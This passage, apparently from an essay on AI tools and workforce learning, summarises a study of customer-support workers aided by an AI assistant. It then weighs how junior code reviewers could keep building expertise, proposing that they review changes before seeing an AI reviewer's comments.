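Other evidence points the opposite way. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, in *Generative AI at Work* (2025), studied about 5,000 customer-support workers whose AI assistant had learned from past conversations, particularly those of the best performers. With the assistant, workers resolved about 15% more problems per hour on average, and the newest and least skilled gained the most. Workers who had used it still did better during outages than before they had it, so they seem to have learned from its suggestions. The most skilled workers gained little, though the assistant had learned from them, and the researchers ask whether they should be paid for their contribution.

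None of these studies followed juniors for the years it takes to become an expert reviewer. Customer support agents quickly learn whether they solved the customer's problem, but a bad approval may cause no trouble until long after the reviewer has forgotten it. The surgical study seems closer to review, which also depends on seeing rare cases and being responsible for the decision.

Juniors can still get some practice if the company has them review a sample of changes before they see the AI's comments, and then explain every disagreement to a senior colleague. If a junior reviews four changes a week at an hour each, that takes roughly 200 hours a year, plus the senior's time. The disagreements would also help show where the AI reviewer is wrong, and the senior's explanations would give the company knowledge it hasn't yet captured.
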